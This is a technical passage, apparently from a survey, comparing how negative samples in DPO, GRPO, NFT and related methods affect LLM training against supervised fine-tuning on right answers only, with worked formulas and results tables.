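Xiao and colleagues found that the model learned little from pairs with similar rewards, whereas PNS is designed to produce rejected solutions that score about as well as correct ones. These can be consistent because the labels come from different sources. In mathematics, the final answer identifies the worse solution even when the reasoning looks equally good. In open-ended writing, the reward score is the label, so a small difference in reward may mean that neither answer is really worse.

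The best range of rejected answers therefore depends on how reliable the label is. A rejected answer should contain a mistake that the model makes often enough for removing it to matter. The developer also needs good evidence that the answer is worse than the preferred one, and the two must differ enough that the penalty doesn't lower the probability of both. If a reward model is the only judge, answers with rewards between μ − 2σ and μ are a reasonable choice. If the final answer can be checked reliably, convincing mistakes are usable too.

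Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, gives an example with two good answers, where the preferred one has a reward of 0.95 and the rejected one 0.91. Plain DPO treats the rejected answer as simply wrong. Lan's method, MaPPO, uses the reward scores to adjust the weight on the rejected answer, so that training doesn't lower the probability of a good answer just because another is slightly better. Cooling-weighted DPO similarly adjusts the weight on rejected answers that are too unlikely.

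Keeping only the most plausible negatives also raises the share that are mislabelled. Suppose 5% of the solutions a grader marked wrong are in fact right, because of a faulty answer key or an unusual format. If a developer keeps only the most convincing tenth of the solutions marked wrong, and four-fifths of the right ones survive, they make up 40% of what remains. Such errors can be far more common than 5%. An automatic judge attributed 71% of Tian and colleagues' mathematical negatives to faulty grading.

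In an ablation in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, the generator's reward no longer required wrong answers, so correct solutions could enter the data as rejected ones. DPO on these pairs cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average mathematics score from 33.28 to 26.99 and its average on ARC and GPQA from 57.93 to 49.76. The full method raised these averages to 34.53 and 61.83. The paper attributes the drop to a missing contrast between the two solutions in each pair. But a missing contrast alone would have left the scores roughly unchanged, so a loss of six to eight points suggests that training was lowering the probability of correct reasoning.

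## Direct comparisons with supervised fine-tuning

Methods that use negatives lower the probability of bad outputs, and many also train on samples from the current model. Either difference from SFT could explain a gain over it, so the most informative experiments change only one.

### When good answers are rare

Tajwar and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in April 2024, on models that are now old. They began with a toy policy that reads one token and writes ten, choosing each from a vocabulary of 100. The reward favoured tokens the policy rarely wrote in one version of the task, and tokens it already wrote often in the other.

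One study compared SFT on the highest-scoring samples from a fixed set with IPO, a contrastive loss similar to DPO, on the same set. IPO learned a better policy in both versions of the experiment. Adding a term to SFT that lowered the probability of bad samples removed most of the gap, which is good evidence that the negative gradient caused it. IPO's lead over the best form of SFT was smaller when the policy already favoured the rewarded tokens. When the output was also cut to a single token, SFT did better than IPO.

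They then trained language models on preferences about length alone. When the reward favoured the shortest possible answers, which the model rarely wrote, DPO produced much shorter answers than SFT on the preferred answers. The same happened when they truncated about 95% of the responses in the training data, so that the data no longer resembled the model's own output. When the reward favoured answers of average length, the two methods did about equally well.

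To measure the effect of fresh samples, one experiment varied how many outputs the trainer collected before training on them in batches of 64. When it collected more at once, the last outputs were more out of date by the time the model trained on them. With PPO, fresher samples gave shorter answers sooner when the reward favoured short answers, but made little difference when it favoured answers of average length.

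In tests on two general preference datasets, DPO raised reward model scores more than SFT on the preferred answers did. The tests used Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. In both, SFT also made the rejected answers more likely, although the model never trained on them. We would expect this if the preferred and rejected answers share many features.

On AlpacaFarm, where one model had written both the preferred and rejected answers, DPO lowered the likelihood of both. On UltraFeedback, it raised the likelihood of the preferred answer and lowered that of the rejected one. Tajwar and colleagues think this is because UltraFeedback's answers come from models of different ability and so differ more, an explanation consistent with later work on likelihood displacement. The two experiments also used different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

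Online DPO samples new pairs from the current model throughout training, so it has both fresh samples and a negative gradient. In the tests that favoured short answers, it beat DPO on fixed pairs, SFT on fresh samples and PPO. Fresh samples and the negative gradient therefore seem to help in different ways.

### Mode-seeking and mode-covering

Tajwar and colleagues explain both effects with one idea. Let q be the target, which is the distribution over outputs with the best balance of reward and closeness to the reference model, and let π be the current model. There are two ways to measure how far apart they are:

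KL(q‖π) = Σ q · log(q/π)

KL(π‖q) = Σ π · log(π/q)

KL(q‖π) is large when the model π rarely writes something that the target q makes likely. Reducing it is mode-covering because it spreads the model's probability over all the good outputs, and SFT on a fixed dataset works this way. KL(π‖q) is large when the model often writes something that the target makes unlikely. Reducing it is mode-seeking because the model can make quick progress by concentrating on a few good outputs. Training on fresh samples from the model is mode-seeking, whether by reinforcement learning or by SFT on the best samples.

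If each output has its own logit, one step of size η changes the logits as follows:

Mode-covering: η · (q − π)

Mode-seeking: η · π · [log(q/π) + KL(π‖q)]

Suppose a model can answer 17 × 6 in three ways, two of which are right. The table shows one step of size 1.

| Answer | Target | Model before | After a mode-covering step | After a mode-seeking step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "102" | 45% | 30% | 40.8% | 48.5% |
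| "one hundred and two" | 45% | 10% | 16.6% | 14.2% |
| "112" | 10% | 60% | 42.6% | 37.3% |

The mode-covering step raises the logit of "one hundred and two" the most, because that answer is furthest below its target. The mode-seeking step favours "102", which the model already writes more often, and moves more probability to right answers overall (63% against 57%). Both kinds of training would eventually reach the target in this simple setting, but the difference matters because developers usually stop training long before that.

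DPO fits this scheme less well. Tajwar and colleagues classify it as mode-seeking because the probability it takes from rejected outputs goes mainly to the model's most likely outputs. The squeezing effect works the same way, so this shift helps only if those outputs are good. Tajwar and colleagues' proof for contrastive losses shows only that, on suitable data, training with a negative gradient widens the margin between good and bad outputs at least as fast as training without one.

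### Learning from wrong answers through a likelihood

When a program can check answers, a trainer can use rejection fine-tuning, which samples several fresh answers per problem, discards the wrong ones, runs SFT on the rest and repeats. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) extended this method in *NFT* (negative-aware fine-tuning) to learn from the wrong answers too, while still maximising a likelihood.

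Let p be the share of a problem's answers that the old model gets right. The old model is then a mixture of a good policy, which writes only its right answers, and a bad one, which writes only its wrong answers:

π_old = p · π⁺ + (1 − p) · π⁻

For example, suppose the old model answers 17 × 6 with 112 (50% of the time), 102 (30%), 92 (15%) or 12 (5%). Then p is 0.3. The good policy always answers 102, and the bad one answers 112 (71% of the time), 92 (21%) or 12 (7%).

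The trainer wants the new model π to match the good policy. Rearranging the mixture gives the bad policy that π implies:

π_bad = (π_old − p · π) / (1 − p)

NFT trains this implied policy to make the wrong answers more likely. Since π_old and p are fixed, π_bad can give 112 more probability only if π gives it less. When π_bad gives 112 the correct probability of 71%, π gives it none. NFT doesn't need a second model, because π_bad is just a formula.

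With R = π/π_old, the losses are:

Right answer: −log R

Wrong answer: −log[(1 − pR) / (1 − p)]

The first is ordinary SFT, apart from a constant, so a right answer's gradient has a coefficient of 1. Differentiating the second gives a wrong answer a coefficient of −pR/(1 − pR). Before the first step on a new batch, R = 1 and this equals −p/(1 − p). Multiplying both coefficients by a weight for the problem, √((1 − p)/p), gives:

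Right answer: √((1 − p)/p)

Wrong answer: −√(p/(1 − p))

These coefficients are exactly GRPO's advantages. With one right answer in eight, they are +2.65 and −0.38, as before. If the weight is 1 − p instead, they become 1 − p and −p, the same as in Dr. GRPO. In both cases the coefficients in a group add up to zero, so the contributions from an opening shared by all the answers cancel. NFT has this property even though its loss never explicitly compares two answers.

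NFT matches GRPO only while training is strictly on-policy. After several steps on one batch, GRPO stops penalising a wrong answer's tokens once their probability ratios fall below the clipping limit, while NFT's penalty fades gradually. With p = 0.5, the size of NFT's coefficient drops from 1 to 0.33 once the wrong answer is half as likely as before. If a wrong answer becomes more likely, the penalty would grow without limit as R approaches 1/p, so Chen and colleagues cap it. Runs with a much looser cap did worse.

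NFT applies the loss to each token separately but approximates every token's mixing weight with the problem's success rate. The correct weight would be the chance of success given the text so far, which would drop where the solution goes wrong. NFT therefore has no better way than GRPO to locate a mistake.

### Results against right answers only

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen models on 17,000 mathematics problems and kept the data and most settings the same for every method. All the methods sampled fresh answers. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics tests.

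| Training | Uses wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | No | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.9 | – |
| GRPO | Yes | 49.5 | – |
| DAPO | Yes | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | Yes | 51.7 | 59.2 |

NFT beats rejection fine-tuning by 3.4 points on the 7B model and 6.4 on the 32B model, though training on right answers alone still produces roughly 80% of NFT's improvement on both. Chen and colleagues suggest that negative examples matter more for larger models, but this is hard to judge from two models, especially since only the 7B model had already been specialised in mathematics.

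Using negatives doesn't guarantee a large gain either. GRPO leads rejection fine-tuning by only 1.2 points, while NFT leads GRPO by 2.2, although the two can make the same first update on each batch. A method's later updates on that batch, when the samples are slightly stale, seem to matter as much as whether it uses wrong answers.

Some of the shortfall in rejection fine-tuning may come from how it weights problems. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that sampling the same number of answers for every problem biases the accepted answers towards easy problems. With eight samples each, a problem that the model always solves contributes eight training examples, while a problem it solves once contributes one. GRPO gives the always-solved problem no weight. Chen and colleagues found that extra weight on hard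 problems improved NFT, and a trainer could add such weights without using negative examples.

Discriminative fine-tuning, another extension of SFT from 2025, uses the base model's outputs as negatives. The model is likely to write these negatives, but some may be as good as the answers in the dataset, and lowering the probability of those would do harm.

### How close right answers alone can get

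Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found an even smaller role for negatives. They trained two models on problems from a set of about 860,000, with four fresh answers per problem, and tuned each method separately. Besides ordinary rejection fine-tuning, they tested RAFT++, which also uses only right answers but adds GRPO's probability ratios and clipping. The table shows average percentage accuracy on three mathematics tests.

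| Training | Uses wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8 | – |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Yes | 56.4 | 28.5 |

On Qwen, GRPO scores 4 points higher than ordinary rejection fine-tuning, but RAFT++, which uses no negatives, comes within 0.2 points of GRPO. Most of GRPO's apparent advantage therefore came from how it handles stale samples. Stale-sample handling is less likely to explain NFT's lead over rejection fine-tuning, because NFT's loss on correct answers is an ordinary log-likelihood with no clipping.

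Iterative DPO does worst of the trained Qwen models here, even though it trains on both fresh samples and negative examples. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, it only slightly outperformed rejection fine-tuning. Online DPO's success in the tests on answer length doesn't seem to carry over to mathematics.

The small gap between RAFT++ and GRPO makes sense because, averaged over many fresh samples, raising the probability of right answers and lowering that of wrong ones push the model in the same direction. For the first step on a batch, wrong answers can make the gradient estimate less noisy but can't change its average direction, though GRPO's division by the standard deviation does change how much each problem counts. This doesn't apply to a fixed dataset, where SFT on good answers and DPO can push the model in different directions on average. That may be why Tajwar and colleagues found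 a clear advantage for negatives in their offline tests.

Entropy, the randomness of a model's outputs, still matters over a long run. Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations. Its entropy then fell to a low level, its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it. Zhu and colleagues saw the same fall in entropy when they reinforced only correct answers. Chen and colleagues saw entropy fall under rejection fine-tuning and rise under NFT and DAPO.

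Raising the upper clipping limit can also slow this loss of variety, without using negatives. When Xiong and colleagues raised RAFT++'s limit from 1.2 to 1.28, as in DAPO, the Llama model's entropy was more stable and its training reward improved late in the run.

### Problems with no right answer

Xiong and colleagues also tried to find out why GRPO beats Reinforce, an older algorithm that multiplies each answer's gradient by its raw reward. Here the reward was +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If all four answers to a problem are wrong, Reinforce lowers the probability of all four, with no right answer to reinforce. This happens often on hard problems. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time will get all four attempts wrong 41% of the time.

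Removing groups in which every sampled answer was wrong improved the Llama model's training reward more than any other single change. Removing groups in which every answer was right had little effect, as did dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage over Reinforce is that it doesn't train on problems where every sampled answer is wrong. This doesn't explain GRPO's advantage over SFT on right answers, because that method doesn't train on those problems either.

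One of their runs fits this explanation poorly. Subtracting the group's mean reward also gives every answer in an all-wrong group a coefficient of zero, so it should have helped about as much as removing those groups. Yet the run that made only this change moved further from the starting model and earned no more reward. The treatment of groups with both right and wrong answers must matter too.

Reinforce-Rej drops groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and otherwise leaves Reinforce unchanged. Its results cast some doubt on the view that group-relative training works because the pushes on shared features cancel exactly. In a group with one right answer and three wrong ones, the coefficients are +1, −1, −1 and −1, so an opening common to all four gets a net push of −2. If three are right, the net push is +2. Reinforce-Rej still matches GRPO on both models. Pushes from hard and easy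 problems may offset each other for features common to many problems, such as layout. The tests measured only accuracy, so they could have missed damage to style or formatting.

### What negative updates do over a whole run

Final scores don't reveal when during training the negative updates help. To study this, Wang and colleagues used a method called endpoint probing. They collected the fully trained model's answers to held-out prompts, then went back to earlier checkpoints and computed:

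δ = ∇L_end · ∇L

L_end is the SFT loss on those final answers, and L is any part of the training loss. If δ is positive, a small step on L makes the final answers more likely. Because gradients add, the researchers could compute δ at the same checkpoint separately for the part of the loss that makes good outputs more likely and the part that makes bad ones less likely. In checks on DPO and PPO, δ predicted the actual effect of one step almost perfectly.

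Researchers trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B with DPO and PPO on UltraFeedback. They trained three other models with GRPO on function calling, shop customer service, and mathematics.

| Training and prompts | Upward pushes on good outputs | Downward pushes on bad outputs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, prompts like those in training | Towards the final answers | No clear effect |
| DPO, prompts from another dataset, early | Towards | Away |
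| DPO, prompts from another dataset, late | Away | Towards |
| PPO and GRPO, throughout | Towards | Away |

In DPO, negative updates therefore helped shape the final answers only late in training, and only for prompts outside the training distribution. Wang and colleagues suggest that this could be how DPO generalises better than SFT to unfamiliar prompts, but they did not test that link directly.

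A component that points away from the final answers can still be useful. Training on only the preferred answers early in the run gave a lower win rate against the SFT model than DPO did. This is close to a direct comparison with SFT, since the remaining loss is the SFT loss with DPO's weights. Removing the preferred answers late in the run also lowered the win rate. The paper takes both results as evidence that the opposing component regularises training. The second result is weaker evidence, because training on negatives alone tends to damage a model anyway.

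In PPO and GRPO, the upward and downward pushes largely offset each other. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that negative updates keep the model exploring other answers, though they note that they can't tell from the scores whether it finds better ones. A simpler explanation is that the right rollouts, the wrong rollouts and the final answers share much of their wording and layout, because they all come from versions of the same model. Raising the probability of the right rollouts makes that shared text more likely, and lowering the probability of the wrong ones makes it less likely. The two pushes would then have opposite scores even if neither affected exploration.

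This explanation doesn't account for the reversal in DPO. Old data doesn't account for it either, because the reversal also appeared in an online DPO run on pairs freshly sampled from the model. The loss and how it weights examples are more likely causes.

### Changing the balance during training

Wang and colleagues used these findings to design a version of DPO that starts with most of the weight on preferred answers and gradually shifts it to rejected ones:

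L = 2(1 − λ) · L⁺ + 2λ · L⁻

Here L⁺ is the part of the DPO loss that raises the probability of preferred answers, and L⁻ is the part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. λ rises from 0 to 1 over a chosen interval, and λ = 0.5 gives ordinary DPO. For Qwen3-1.7B, the chosen schedule uses only preferred answers for the first 100 steps and only rejected ones after step 200. Qwen3-1.7B models trained with alternative schedules won 83.6–87.9% of comparisons with the SFT model on AlpacaEval, against 72.1% for DPO. For Llama3-8B, the range was 69.5–77.5%, against 67.1% for DPO. The win rates are not corrected for answer length.

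These gains are hard to reconcile with the ablations. The Qwen schedule removes negative updates early and positive updates late, and removing either had lowered the win rate. One possible explanation is that the schedule also doubles the weight on the remaining updates, which the ablations did not do. Leaving out negatives early may also hurt performance at first but give the model a better starting point for the later stage, since a model that has first learned to imitate the preferred answers may learn more from the contrast.

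For PPO and GRPO, they varied only the strength of the negative part. The adjusted versions scored higher on every model and task, averaged over three runs. However, the schedule they selected for GRPO on function calling never weakens the negative part by more than 0.1%, which is unlikely to have caused a real improvement. On mathematics they kept the negative part at 90% strength, and on the customer service task they strengthened it as more groups became fully successful. These results don't support a general rule about how strong the penalties in GRPO should be.

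### Conditions that favour each method

The table combines these comparisons with relevant results from earlier sections. In the rows that favour SFT, the outputs to imitate are good ones.

| Condition | Method it favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data, and the model often writes good answers already | SFT | Tajwar and colleagues found little or no benefit from negatives in most such tests |
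| Fixed data, and the model rarely writes good answers | DPO or another contrastive loss | Tajwar and colleagues found this in toy, length and general preference tests on older models |
| Preferred answers no better than the model's own | DPO on pairs with a clear difference in quality | Geng and colleagues saw SFT lower scores and DPO raise them, though Curci and colleagues had less success |
| Checkable answers and a short run | SFT on fresh right answers, with clipping | Xiong and colleagues saw it learn faster than GRPO at first |
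| Checkable answers and a long run | GRPO, DAPO or NFT | Chen and colleagues found gains of 1 to 7 points over SFT on right answers; Xiong and colleagues found less than 1 point once SFT also used clipping |
| Checkable answers and many attempts per problem | Penalties on wrong answers, with little or no reward for right ones | Zhu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found higher pass@k, mostly on Qwen models |
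| No right answer among the samples | Skipping the problem | Xiong and colleagues found that this improved Reinforce, but didn't isolate the reason |
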